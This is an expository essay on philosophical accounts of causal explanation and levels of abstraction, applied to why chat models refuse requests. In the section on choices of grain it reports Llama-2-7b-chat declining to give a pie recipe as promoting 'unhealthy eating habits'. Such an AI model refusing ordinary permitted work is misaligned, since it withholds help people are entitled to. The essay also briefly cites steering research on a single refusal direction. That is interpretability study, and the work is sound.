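# Levels of abstraction in explanations of what learned models do

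## Variables, interventions and refusals: the background

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's requests and to refuse some of them. Suppose someone asks such a model how to build a pipe bomb, and it refuses. One explanation is that the request was harmful. It is also true that the request concerned weapons, that it contained the word "bomb", and that numbers inside the network took particular values while the model processed the text.

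These four answers cite different features of the same case and lead to different predictions about other cases. Someone who accepts the answer about the word will expect the model to refuse a request for a bath bomb recipe, while someone who accepts the answer about harm will expect it to help with the bath bomb but refuse a request for a forged prescription, which has nothing to do with weapons. Philosophers of science discuss the choice between such answers as a question about levels of explanation, or levels of abstraction.

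A why-question can have several correct answers. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire. A lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations, because it is very unlikely that both started the fire. The lightning strike and climate change are not rivals, because one explains the fire at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate. It is less obvious which explanations of the refusal compete. If the model would have refused any text containing "bomb", then the harmfulness of this request did not affect the outcome, and the answer citing the word and the answer citing the harmfulness are rivals. The answer about numbers inside the network competes with neither, because any feature of the request that led to the refusal must have done so through those numbers.

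### Variables and values

The explanandum is whatever an explanation is meant to explain. When a cook asks why the milk boiled over, the explanandum is that the milk boiled over. In this report, it is usually whether a model refuses. A variable is a feature that can take different values. The setting of a stove is a variable with the values off, low and high, and whether a model refuses is a variable with the values yes and no.

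James Woodward, a philosopher of science whose account of causal explanation is the starting point for much of this debate, argues in *Downward Causation and Levels* that only variables, not things, can stand in causal relations. Strictly speaking, milk boils over because the stove is set to high rather than low; the stove itself is not the cause. This matters for neural networks, where people readily say that a neuron or a circuit "causes" a behaviour. In the neuron's case, the variable is its activity, and the causal claim remains vague until someone says which values of the activity go with which behaviour.

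Some variables are coarser than others. Whether a patient has a fever is a coarser variable than their thermometer reading, because it treats 38.6 and 39.4 degrees as the same value. We can work out from the reading whether the patient has a fever, but we can't recover the reading from knowing that they have one. Mathematically, a many-to-one function maps the fine variable to the coarse one.

This ranking does not cover every pair. The exact wording of a request, together with its setting, is finer than both "harmful: yes or no" and "concerns weapons: yes or no", but neither of those two variables is finer than the other. A question about the history of the longbow concerns weapons but does no harm, while the forged prescription is harmful but involves no weapon. The answers about the refusal therefore do not form a single order from coarse to fine. The numbers inside the network do not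 fit into such an order either, because they are effects of the request's wording, not a more detailed description of it.

### Interventions

Correlation alone does not show which variables make a difference. A barometer needle drops before a storm because falling air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down will not bring on a storm. An intervention changes one variable from outside, in such a way that any change in a second variable can only be due to the change in the first. On Woodward's view, roughly, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second.

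The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions that Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock place on an intervention. In the example of the needle and the storm, the needle is the variable to change and the storm is the possible effect.

- The intervention alone must fix the needle's position, so that air pressure no longer has any say in it.
- The intervention must not affect the storm by a route that bypasses the needle. Drug trials can fail on this point: if being handed a pill makes patients feel better, they may recover although the drug does nothing.
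- Nothing that influences the storm by another route may cause the intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to put the needle breaks this rule.
- The intervention must leave all other causes of the storm as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the needle to the storm.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. If someone observes that a barometer's needle is low, the probability of a storm, written P(storm | needle low), is higher than the probability of a storm in general. If someone sets the needle low, the probability, written P(storm | do(needle low)), is the same as the probability of a storm in general.

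If we replace "bomb" with "birdhouse" in the request about the pipe bomb, the chat model will very likely answer instead of refusing. This tells us little about the effect of the word itself, because the edit also removes the harm. Asking for the same instructions with "explosive device" in place of "bomb" comes closer to an intervention on the word alone.

### How a language model arrives at a refusal

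The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries. The lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network uses a token's list and the lists for earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a refusal such as "I can't help with that" in the same way as any other reply, one token at a time.

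Weights, unlike activations, are numbers that training has fixed, and the network uses them to compute every update. They are the same for every request, so if a model answers a question about birdhouses and refuses one about bombs, the difference inside the network has to lie in the activations.

One could in principle write down the entire procedure as a single enormous mathematical function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, think that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. That is a strong claim, since the function determines the probability of every possible reply to every possible request. But the function doesn't show which of its billions of numbers matter for refusals and which could have been different without affecting them, and this is what someone who asks "why did it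 refuse?" wants to know.

Researchers therefore look for simpler variables in the activations. A list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is a line in that space. For example, a network with only two activations might have the values (2, 1). Multiplying these by the matching entries of the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and adding the results gives how far the point lies along that direction: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The point (6, −2) lies just as far along it, since 6 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 2. The amount along a direction is therefore a coarse variable, with a single value for many different states of the network.

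Steering means adding a direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. Adding three times the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the point (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which lies 5 units along the direction instead of 2, while its position at right angles to the direction stays the same. This lets researchers intervene on a variable inside the network instead of only reading it. Millière and Buckner explain the difference with a pond. If block letters that spell a word are thrown into the water, someone with good enough instruments might decode the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think that the pond uses the word. Similarly, a researcher may be able to tell from the activations whether a request is harmful even if the network's reply does not depend on that information. Steering can show that the reply does depend on it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used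 interventions of this kind on 13 open-source chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

Developers train refusal into a model at a late stage. In a long first phase, the model only learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful ones. However, *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models can already refuse requests before any safety fine-tuning, and that a refusal direction from the chat versions of two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, carries over to their base versions. Ordinary text may still not be enough to teach refusal. A comment under the paper points out that neither base model had learned from unfiltered web text, and that the training data for Qwen's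 next generation included text written by an earlier Qwen model. Some of a base model's refusals may well be copies of a chat model's refusals.

### Three senses of "level"

The word "level" causes trouble in this area because people use it for at least three different things.

"Level" can mean how coarse the variables are. In this sense, "fever" is at a higher level than the thermometer reading, and "harmful" is at a higher level than the wording of the request.

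"Level" can also refer to parts and wholes. Neurons make up circuits and circuits make up a network, much as molecules make up cells and cells make up an animal. How much of the network a description covers has little to do with how coarse it is. A complete list of activations describes the whole network in very fine detail, whereas saying only whether one neuron is active describes a tiny part coarsely. A direction in activation space is hard to place among the parts because it usually involves many neurons.

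The third use comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three kinds of question about any system that processes information. The first is about what task the system performs and what an ideal solution would look like, the second is about what representations and procedure it uses, and the third is about how these are physically realised. A cash register's task is addition, so the order in which the cashier rings up the items doesn't affect the total. The same procedure can be physically realised in very different ways. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

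Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to language models and show how much the task alone can explain. They cite tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the right answer was 29. Their explanation, which does not refer to activations, is that "30" appears more often than "29" in written text, and that a system trained to predict text will do better with likely answers. The scheme is harder to apply at its lowest level, physical realisation. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons at this level, but these "neurons" are steps in a program that runs on chips, so one could equally count them as part of the procedure.

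Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn against confusing these senses. They also complain that researchers tend to pick a level of abstraction because earlier studies used it. For example, many looked for meaningful variables in single neurons until evidence suggested that directions might be a better place to look.

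How abstract an explanation of a refusal should be depends on how coarse its variables should be. Robertson and Wilson point out that one can always get a coarser description by dropping a decimal place, but that usually nobody learns anything from it. Preferring the coarser variable therefore requires a further reason, which Woodward looks for in facts about which details matter. In a footnote to *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), Woodward recommends a "very deflationary" reading of levels, on which talk of levels merely expresses local claims about conditional independence. Each such claim is that further detail makes no difference to a particular explanandum once certain coarse variables have their values.

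The word "local" is important here because the same details can be irrelevant to one explanandum and essential to another. Woodward's example in *Downward Causation and Levels* is the atomic nucleus. To explain how atoms combine into molecules, a chemist needs little more than the mass and charge of each nucleus and can ignore the forces inside it, but an explanation of radioactive decay has to include those forces. There is therefore no general answer to how much detail about nuclei an explanation needs. Knowing what is part of what doesn't settle which details matter either, since electrons are parts of molecules just as nuclei are, and the chemist cannot ignore the electrical forces on them.

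In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward doubts that any single account could capture all the uses of the word "level", and he thinks it would be arbitrary to privilege one of them. The deflationary reading is still the useful one for refusals, because it replaces the vague question of which level is right with one that an experiment can address. The experiment would hold the harmfulness of the request fixed and test whether its wording still affects whether the model refuses.

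### Three choices of grain

Any claim about why a model refuses requests involves deciding how finely to describe them. One can sort them into harmful and harmless, sort them by topic, or treat each wording as a separate case.

Researchers also have to decide how to classify the responses, a step that is easy to overlook. "Refused" and "complied" don't cover every case. *Refusal mechanisms*, a write-up of experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, includes a reply that first declines to give instructions for making a pie, because such food might "promote unhealthy eating habits", and then offers tips for making one, starting with fresh fruit.

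One can also describe the network's states by the full list of activations, by the amount along a single direction, or by whether that amount exceeds some threshold. Saying only that the model refused because the request was harmful leaves open which description is meant. The claim that a direction controls refusal settles this, but one must still specify which requests and replies it covers.

These choices are independent of one another, and a claim that is true under one combination can be false under another. For example, Llama refused to help with the pie if every reply that opens with an apology or a disclaimer counts as a refusal, but it helped if the test is whether the reply contains any advice on making pies.

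## What makes one causal explanation better than another

One true explanation of a refusal can be much better than another. Suppose a model refuses all harmful requests, including one for instructions to build a pipe bomb. It is true that the model refused because the request was about building a pipe bomb, since it would have answered a question about building a birdhouse. But someone who knows only this, and not that the model refuses all harmful requests, has no reason to expect it to refuse to forge a prescription. Woodward therefore separates whether a causal claim is true from how well it explains.

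### A minimal condition for causation

According to Woodward's condition for the truth of a causal claim, (M*), a variable X causes a variable Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention would change the value of Y by changing the value of X in B.

Suppose X is the amount of smoke in a kitchen (none, a wisp or a lot) and Y is whether the smoke alarm sounds. If going from no smoke to a lot would set off the alarm, then X causes Y, even if a wisp would not set it off. X still causes Y even though the alarm would stay quiet with a flat battery, because the causal claim only has to hold in some background circumstances.

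The condition is easy to meet because, as Franklin-Hall (2014) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, one sort of intervention in one particular background is enough. If toast is the only thing that ever burns in a kitchen, then burning toast and setting the toaster too high both count as causes of the alarm sounding. Woodward also considers a stricter condition, (M**), under which every intervention that changes X from x1 to x2 must change Y in the same way, but he thinks claims of very different quality can meet either condition.

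If a model refuses one request and answers another that differs from it in only one feature, then that feature causes refusals in the sense of (M*). But this single pair doesn't show whether the feature matters in any other request.

### What-if questions and depth

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast deep explanations, such as Newton's explanation of the tides, with shallow ones, such as "the car accelerated because Mary depressed the gas pedal". On their account, an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about how the outcome would have differed if the cited variables had taken other values. The pedal explanation implies that the car would not have accelerated if Mary had not pressed the pedal, but it doesn't answer what would have happened in a different gear or on a steeper hill.

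Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, compare two explanations of how long an object dropped from the Tower of Pisa takes to land. Galileo's law gives the time as t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is a constant, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes about 3.4 seconds to fall 56 metres and 2.4 seconds to fall half that distance. Newton's theory gives the same times, but it also explains the value of g through the equation g = GM/R², where G is a constant of nature, M is the Earth's mass and R is its radius. We can therefore work out that if the Earth had been twice as massive but no larger, g would have doubled and the fall from 56 metres would have taken 2.4 seconds. We cannot work this out from Galileo's law because it does not include the Earth's mass.

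Woodward adds that an explanation answers a what-if question only if someone who has the explanation can read the answer off or work it out. It is not enough that the answer follows in principle from some theory. He compares this to the difference between knowing that a theorem has a proof and having the proof. This condition is important in his dispute with philosophers who think that, by his standards, fundamental physics would always give the best explanation. It is also why the enormous function that describes a whole network does not, on its own, explain a model's refusal.

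### Two kinds of stability

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background circumstances change. Background circumstances are anything the cause and effect variables don't describe, such as the state of the battery when smoke sets off an alarm. Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, offers stability as an alternative to the common view that explanations in fields such as biology and economics must cite laws. Unlike lawfulness, stability comes in degrees, so a generalisation with exceptions can still explain.

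Blanchard and colleagues argue that people use the word "stability" for two different virtues, which they call breadth and guidance. One generalisation is broader than another if it holds in all the circumstances where the other does, and in some more. For example, pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, but only by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms".

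An explanation gives guidance by stating the conditions on which a causal relation depends. High levels of low-density cholesterol are a major risk factor for heart disease, while high levels of high-density cholesterol are largely harmless. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" are true of exactly the same patients, so neither is broader. But a doctor who knows only the first might treat someone whose high cholesterol is the high-density kind.

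The two virtues can conflict. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. It cures some patients with another variant and makes others worse, and doctors can't predict which. "The treatment causes recovery" covers everyone it cures. "Among patients with the first variant, the treatment causes recovery" leaves out the people with the second variant whom it cures, but a doctor can act on it safely. Which generalisation is better depends on whether the doctor cares more about curing as many people as possible or about not harming anyone.

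Counting the what-if questions an explanation answers measures only its guidance. Newton's theory is deeper than Galileo's law because it makes explicit the dependence on the Earth's mass, which Galileo's law leaves implicit. But if we explain Jane's embolism by her pregnancy, we can say what would have happened if she had not been pregnant, and if we explain it by her thrombosis, we can say what would have happened without the clot. Neither explanation answers all the questions that the other does, so Hitchcock and Woodward's account gives no reason to prefer the thrombosis explanation, even though that explanation applies to far more patients.

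Another of Blanchard and colleagues' examples of breadth is less convincing. A gene leads people to take risks, and Mary, who has the gene, went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it, whereas "the gene causes risk-taking" also holds where the main thrill available is reckless driving. The second generalisation is broader, but it is about a different effect. It does not explain why Mary went bungee-jumping rather than driving recklessly. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge the difference between broadening the cause and broadening the effect, but they treat both as breadth because in both cases the outcome depends less on the circumstances.

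Both virtues are relevant to refusals. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers many of them in another language. Adding "in English" to "harmful requests cause refusals" would make the explanation more guiding. One could also look for a variable inside the network that harmful requests in English activate and that leads to a refusal in any language. Such a variable, if it exists, would be like thrombosis, a later link in the causal chain whose effect holds in more circumstances.

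### The pigeon that pecks at red

Much of the debate about how specific a cause should be concerns an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did it peck because the target was scarlet or because it was red?

Most people prefer "red". Yablo's explanation for this is that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning that they should contain enough detail to bring about the effect but no more. He states the condition in terms of more and less specific properties. Scarlet is a more specific version of red, and red is a more specific version of being coloured. As Woodward reports it, a property is proportional to an effect if it meets two requirements:

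- If the target had had any more general property without having this one, the effect would not have occurred.
- If the target had had this property without any given more specific version of it, the effect would still have occurred.

Red meets both requirements. The pigeon would not have pecked if the target had been another colour, but it would still have pecked if the target had been a different shade of red. Scarlet fails the first requirement, because the pigeon would have pecked without it.

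It is less clear what is wrong with "scarlet". Some philosophers, including Christian List and Peter Menzies, hold that a cause must be proportional to its effect, which would make it false that the scarlet colour caused the peck. Woodward thinks it is true that the scarlet colour caused the peck. If we treat this as a claim about a variable with the values scarlet and not scarlet, it meets (M*), because changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pigeon from pecking.

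Woodward distinguishes two flaws in causal claims. A claim can imply a dependence that does not exist, which he calls falsity, or leave out one that does, which he calls omission. For example, smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers. Someone who says that yellow fingers cause cancer makes a false claim, while someone who mentions only smoking's effect on fingers omits its effect on cancer. "Scarlet caused the peck" omits the fact that the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. One of Woodward's reasons for not making proportionality a condition of truth is that omission, unlike truth, comes in degrees.

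Woodward uses "proportionality" only for omissions that result from a poor choice of variable. He admits that this restriction is somewhat arbitrary, because the person who forgets about cancer makes the same basic mistake.

### The 2010 condition and its counterexamples

In 2010, Woodward proposed condition (P), which was meant to apply to variables with any number of values. Under (P), a causal claim should ideally (a) convey accurate information about when the effect will take each of its values, and (b) convey nothing else, so that the alternative values of the cause variable all make a difference to the effect.

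Franklin-Hall takes this to mean that the values of the cause and the effect must match one to one, and she constructs a variable that passes this test but should not. Its only two values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the values match one to one. Yet "the target was scarlet rather than cyan" is surely no better an explanation than "the target was scarlet".

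The method works for almost any event. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever someone puts a weight of at least 20 grams on its back, and someone puts 30 grams there. The natural variable is whether the weight is at least 20 grams. But we can always construct a narrower variable with only two values: the actual weight, 30 grams, and any one weight that would not have led to pecking, such as 10 grams. If this variable also satisfies (P), then (P) gives no reason to prefer the natural one.

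If a model refuses a request about a pipe bomb and answers one about a birdhouse, then a variable with "pipe bomb" and "birdhouse" as its only values matches the model's behaviour on those two requests one to one, but it doesn't explain how the model responds to any other request.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends (P) by restricting which variables we may use. On her view, a variable's values must cover every possibility relevant in the context. A target could have been beige or olive green, so a variable that allows only scarlet and cyan does not qualify. But if the target comes from a factory that makes paint chips in only these two colours, the variable covers all the relevant possibilities and can be used.

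Unlike Woodward, McDonald holds that only proportional causes are genuine causes, so she has to explain ordinary causal claims that seem true but not proportional. One example is the claim that Socrates died because he drank hemlock. He would also have died if he had eaten the leaves, so "drank" looks too specific. McDonald replies that people who make this claim usually assume that the alternative was taking no poison, and relative to that alternative the claim is proportional. This may be how we understand the story, but it makes proportionality depend heavily on which alternatives we consider. Researchers make this choice when they decide which requests to test a language model on. A researcher who uses only requests about bombs and birdhouses can't tell whether the model is responding to bombs in particular or to harmful requests in general.

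Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raise a different objection, to the version of proportionality on which the description of a cause may include no more than the effect requires. They describe a number X that determines another number Y, where both X = 3 and X = 22 lead to Y = 6, as in the function Y = (X − 3)(X − 22) + 6. If X is 3, it seems obvious that this caused Y to be 6. But X = 22 would have had the same result, so the cause is more specific than necessary. Woodward concedes that the example also counts against clause (b) of his own condition. Such relations are not unusual. A plant can die of too little water or too much, and this does not make the amount of water a bad variable for explaining why plants die.

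### Woodward's revised condition

The new version, (P*), compares explanations of the same explanandum that all meet a minimal condition such as (M*) but use different variables. Other things being equal, we should prefer the one that more fully shows what the explanandum depends on, without implying any dependence that does not exist. (P*) does not require the values of cause and effect to match one to one.

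Woodward gives no formula for how fully an explanation displays a pattern of dependence, but we can illustrate the idea by counting. Suppose there are ten targets in different shades, of which three (scarlet, crimson and maroon) are red and seven, including cyan, are not. We then count the targets for which we can tell from the explanation whether the pigeon would peck.

| Values of the cause variable | Meets (M*)? | Meets (P)? | Shades with a definite answer |
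|---|---|---|---|
| Red, not red | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Scarlet, not scarlet | Yes | No: the pigeon pecks at some targets that are not scarlet | 1 |
| Scarlet, cyan | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| All ten shades, with a rule for which ones lead to pecking | Yes | No: different shades have the same effect | 10 |

The "scarlet, not scarlet" variable captures only one dependency, because (M*) guarantees only that some non-scarlet target would have left the pigeon unmoved. By (P*), both scarlet variables are therefore worse than red. The scarlet-cyan variable is no longer a counterexample, because (P*) requires us to compare it with other variables as well as check whether its own values match the effect, and red captures dependencies that it misses.

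Shapiro and Sober's function is not a problem for (P*) either. Stating the whole function shows everything that Y depends on, including that 3 and 22 lead to the same result. "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is still true, but it conveys much less.

(P*) applies only once we have fixed the explanandum, which in the example is whether the pigeon pecks. If we wanted to explain how hard it pecks, and it pecked harder at brighter shades, an explanation that cited only red would leave out something important. Woodward accepts that people's interests determine which explanandum they choose, but he thinks any theory of explanation has to allow for this. Because the explanandum must be fixed, (P*) can't tell us whether "the gene causes risk-taking" is better than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", since these are claims about different effects.

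The last row of the table matters for the debate about levels because it shows that (P*) permits us to use the coarse variable but does not require it. If we list every shade and add a rule that only the three reds lead to pecking, we display exactly the same dependence as we would by saying "red". At most, the list is less concise.

Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, makes a similar point using the example of a picture hook that holds up to 20 pounds. Someone hangs a 32-pound picture on it, and the picture falls. On Yablo's view, the cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. But we can also say that it weighed 32 pounds and add that the hook gives way under anything over 20. The first part of this explanation gives the actual weight, and the second describes how the effect depends on weight. Hitchcock thinks philosophers have overlooked this option because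 they expect a single description of the cause to do both jobs.

He prefers the exact weight because it also helps determine how much it would cost to ship the picture and whether he can lift it, while "more than 20 pounds" is a variable made for this one hook. In his reply, Woodward agrees that explaining several effects together may require a finer variable than explaining any one of them alone. This could easily happen with a language model. The harmfulness of a request may be all we need to explain whether the model refuses, but if we also want to explain why some refusals include a crisis line number, we will probably need to know what the request was about.

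### Red, tickled or electrically stimulated

Franklin-Hall's second objection is that preferring explanations that cover more possibilities might seem to require lumping together everything that could have led to the effect. A pigeon that pecks at red targets might also peck if someone tickled its chin, gave it food or stimulated its brain with an electrode. So "the target was red, or someone tickled the pigeon, or fed it, or stimulated its brain" covers more possibilities than "the target was red", but it is a bad explanation of why the pigeon pecked at the scarlet target.

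Franklin-Hall thinks the problem affects nearly all explanations. Ecologists may explain a fall in the rabbit population by a rise in the fox population. A flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake could also have reduced the rabbit population, but no ecologist would cite a variable that combines all of these with the foxes. She describes explanations that cite such variables as so abstract that they cause "explanatory hypoxia".

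Woodward replies that the objection confuses variables with their values. A single variable cannot have two values at once. For example, a cannonball cannot have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms. But if two variables are distinct, every combination of their values must be logically possible. Someone can show the pigeon a red target and tickle it, do either one without the other, or do neither. Colour and tickling are therefore separate variables, and we should not treat them as two values of one variable.

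The lumped variable leaves out which stimuli are present. If we count only the red target, the tickling and the electrode, each either present or absent, there are eight combinations. The lumped variable is "yes" in the seven where at least one is present, and the pigeon pecks in all seven. If someone blindfolds the pigeon, it will no longer peck when the red target is the only stimulus, but it will still peck in the other six cases. The lumped variable is "yes" in all seven, so we cannot use it to tell the case that changes from the six that don't. With three separate variables we can, because we can represent the blindfold as breaking the link between colour and pecking while the other two links stay in place. We can answer more what-if questions with the separate variables, so they are better by (P*).

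This reply also addresses the feeling that the lumped explanation doesn't tell us what happened. With separate variables, we can say that the target was red and that nobody tickled the pigeon or stimulated its brain. Woodward adds that if the red target alone caused a particular peck, the fact that tickling would also have worked is arguably irrelevant to that peck. It becomes relevant when we want to know what makes pigeons peck in general.

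In a footnote, Franklin-Hall had already considered an explanation with several variables and raised two objections to it. The first is that the explanation would be just as good if we replaced "red, not red" with a finer variable, so red would not be superior. This no longer counts against Woodward, because (P*) is supposed merely to permit the coarse variable. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes this as giving up the ambition to show that higher-level explanations are objectively better. The second objection is that if adding variables improves an explanation, we should keep adding them until we have described every detail of the pigeon's brain. Woodward's answer depends on conditional irrelevance, the idea that some details make no further difference once the values of coarser variables are fixed.

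A third difficulty, which is harder to dismiss, comes from a lumped variable that Franklin-Hall describes. It combines every way of making the pigeon peck with the background conditions each one needs. Its value is "yes" if the target is red, the lighting is good and nothing blocks the pigeon's view, or if someone tickles the pigeon and the nerves in its chin are intact, and so on. The variable is therefore "yes" in exactly the situations in which the pigeon would peck. No change in the background, including the blindfold, can disrupt this connection, so it is as stable as a causal relation can be.

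Woodward's requirement that explanations display their answers rules out this lumped variable only if nobody writes out its definition. In that case, all we learn is that the pigeon pecks in the circumstances that make it peck. Franklin-Hall compares this to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy by its power to make people sleepy. But if somebody writes out the definition in full, we can read off from it what would happen in every situation, just as we could from the separate variables. Woodward then needs an independent reason for keeping distinct variables apart. He offers the test about combinations of values, but says he will not propose a general account of when to lump variables and when to separate them.

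The test also misses some cases. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a pigeon trained to peck at both red and yellow. A target cannot be both red all over and yellow all over, so the colours count as values of one variable, and Woodward's test allows us to combine them into "red or yellow". This may be harmless if we only want to know whether the pigeon will peck. But suppose the pigeon's brain processed the two colours by separate routes, so that damage to one route would stop it from pecking at yellow but not at red. "Red or yellow" would then hide this difference, just as "red or tickled" hides the effect of the blindfold. The survey suggests that Woodward still needs precise criteria for what counts as a single intervention and a single pathway.

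Woodward's reply succeeds against the objection in its original form, because (P*) does not require us to prefer the lumped explanation. But it does not give us a complete rule for recognising lumped variables.

This matters for the claim that a model refuses requests because they are harmful. A request can involve weapons, fraud, both or neither, so weapons and fraud are distinct variables by Woodward's test, and "harmful" might lump them together. If some change to the network would stop the model from refusing requests about weapons but not those about fraud, separate variables would capture a difference that "harmful" misses. "Harmful" would be more like "red" if every change that affected one kind of refusal affected the others equally.

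## When detail can be left out

Biologists don't explain a pigeon's pecking atom by atom, and few of them seem to regard this as a failing. This seems to conflict with the view that explanations get better as they answer more what-if questions. We can answer more of these questions about pecking if we treat colour and tickling as separate variables, and still more if we add variables for the pigeon's eyes, nerves and muscles. On that view, there seems to be no reason to stop before we have described every atom in the bird, and the best explanation of a model's refusal would cite every activation in the network.

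### The argument that more detail is always better

Franklin-Hall argues that, by Woodward's standard, high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished", because they represent fewer of the features the explanandum depends on. She distinguishes two ways of adding detail. One is to describe the same feature more finely, for example by giving a car's exact speed in a bend instead of saying that it was over 30 miles per hour. The other is to describe the mechanism that connects the cause to the effect. For example, we can say only that pressing the accelerator makes a car speed up, or we can also explain how the pedal, the engine and the other parts work together.

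Franklin-Hall thinks that, by Woodward's standard, describing the mechanism always improves an explanation. Suppose someone knows only that pressing a car's pedal makes it speed up. Learning how the parts work would let them also say what would happen if that connection failed, for instance that the car will not speed up if the fuel line is blocked, and they could still answer every question they could answer before.

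Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argues that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper than those within it, and he thinks Woodward's account cannot support this view. His argument assumes that the physical facts determine all the others, including the temperature of a gas and the price of a share. If so, neither could have been different without some physical difference. Any question about what would have happened at another temperature is then also a question about physical variables, and we could in principle answer it with a complete fundamental physics.

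Weslake and Franklin-Hall both accept that nobody can calculate share prices from the behaviour of electrons, and that this is a good practical reason for using economics. They ask which explanation would be best if we had a complete physics and unlimited powers of calculation. Weslake calls the view that the physical explanation would then always be best Fundamentalism, and its denial Autonomy. Franklin-Hall does not argue for Autonomy, but she describes it as widely held and criticises Woodward's account for failing to support it.

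### Weslake's appeal to impossible systems

Weslake proposes that an abstract explanation can be better because it applies to more possible systems, including some that the laws of physics rule out. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, number of molecules N and temperature T, where k is a constant. Real molecules obey quantum mechanics. If they had obeyed Newton's laws instead, a quantum-mechanical explanation would not have applied, but Weslake thinks the ideal gas law would still have held. He concludes that the law explains a gas's behaviour better than quantum mechanics does.

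This would give abstract explanations an advantage that doesn't depend on our limitations. But it is hard to see why impossible systems should matter. Woodward imagines a world in which little men push molecules around so that gases obey the ideal gas law. The story is physically impossible, though arguably not contradictory, and it surely doesn't improve the law's explanation of why the pressure in a real tyre rises on a hot day.

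Woodward thinks the better idea behind the example is that any theory of molecules with certain general features leads to the ideal gas law. Quantum mechanics and some roughly Newtonian models share these features, so we can explain the law by citing them and leaving out the rest of quantum mechanics. These features explain how real gases behave because real gases have them, whether or not imaginary gases do too.

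### Explanations that somebody can produce

Woodward's first reply to the puzzle is that his standard applies only to explanations that somebody can produce. Even if physics determines tomorrow's share prices, nobody can use physics to predict them.

His historical example is superconductivity, the ability of some very cold materials to carry a current without resistance. The physicist Richard Feynman helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, and he knew that it applied to superconductors. Yet in the mid-1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what it depends on. They probably wouldn't have won it if the fundamental theory had already provided the explanation.

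One might object that this makes the quality of an explanation depend on how clever we are. Our abilities do affect which derivations we produce, but Woodward replies that whether someone has written one down is an objective matter. A derivation could count even if no human could follow it.

He also thinks the argument from ideal physics proves too much. Scientists often prefer theories that predict better or have fewer adjustable parameters. Suppose an unimaginably long explanation of share prices in terms of particles would do better on both counts than anything in economics. By Weslake and Franklin-Hall's reasoning, we should then give up these preferences too, even for choosing between two economic models.

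This reply explains why economists can ignore particle physics, but it doesn't help when both a detailed and a less detailed explanation are available. Engineers can give the explanation that cites only the pedal and the one that describes the engine, and researchers can record every activation in a network. For these cases Woodward needs a second reply, which is that extra detail often doesn't help answer further questions about what is being explained.

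### Conditional irrelevance

Suppose we want to explain E, and we have some coarse variables, X, and some finer ones, Y. On Woodward's definition, Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things are true:

- Interventions on each of the variables in X can change E.
- Interventions on Y can change E.
- Once interventions have fixed the values of X, no further intervention on Y that is consistent with those values would change E.

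For example, a café sells coffee for one euro. X is the total value of the coins a customer hands over, Y is which coins they are, and E is whether the customer gets a coffee. Handing over less money would change the outcome, and so would swapping a one-euro coin for a ten-cent coin. But if the total stays at one euro, it doesn't matter whether the customer pays with one coin or ten. Y is therefore irrelevant to E, conditional on X.

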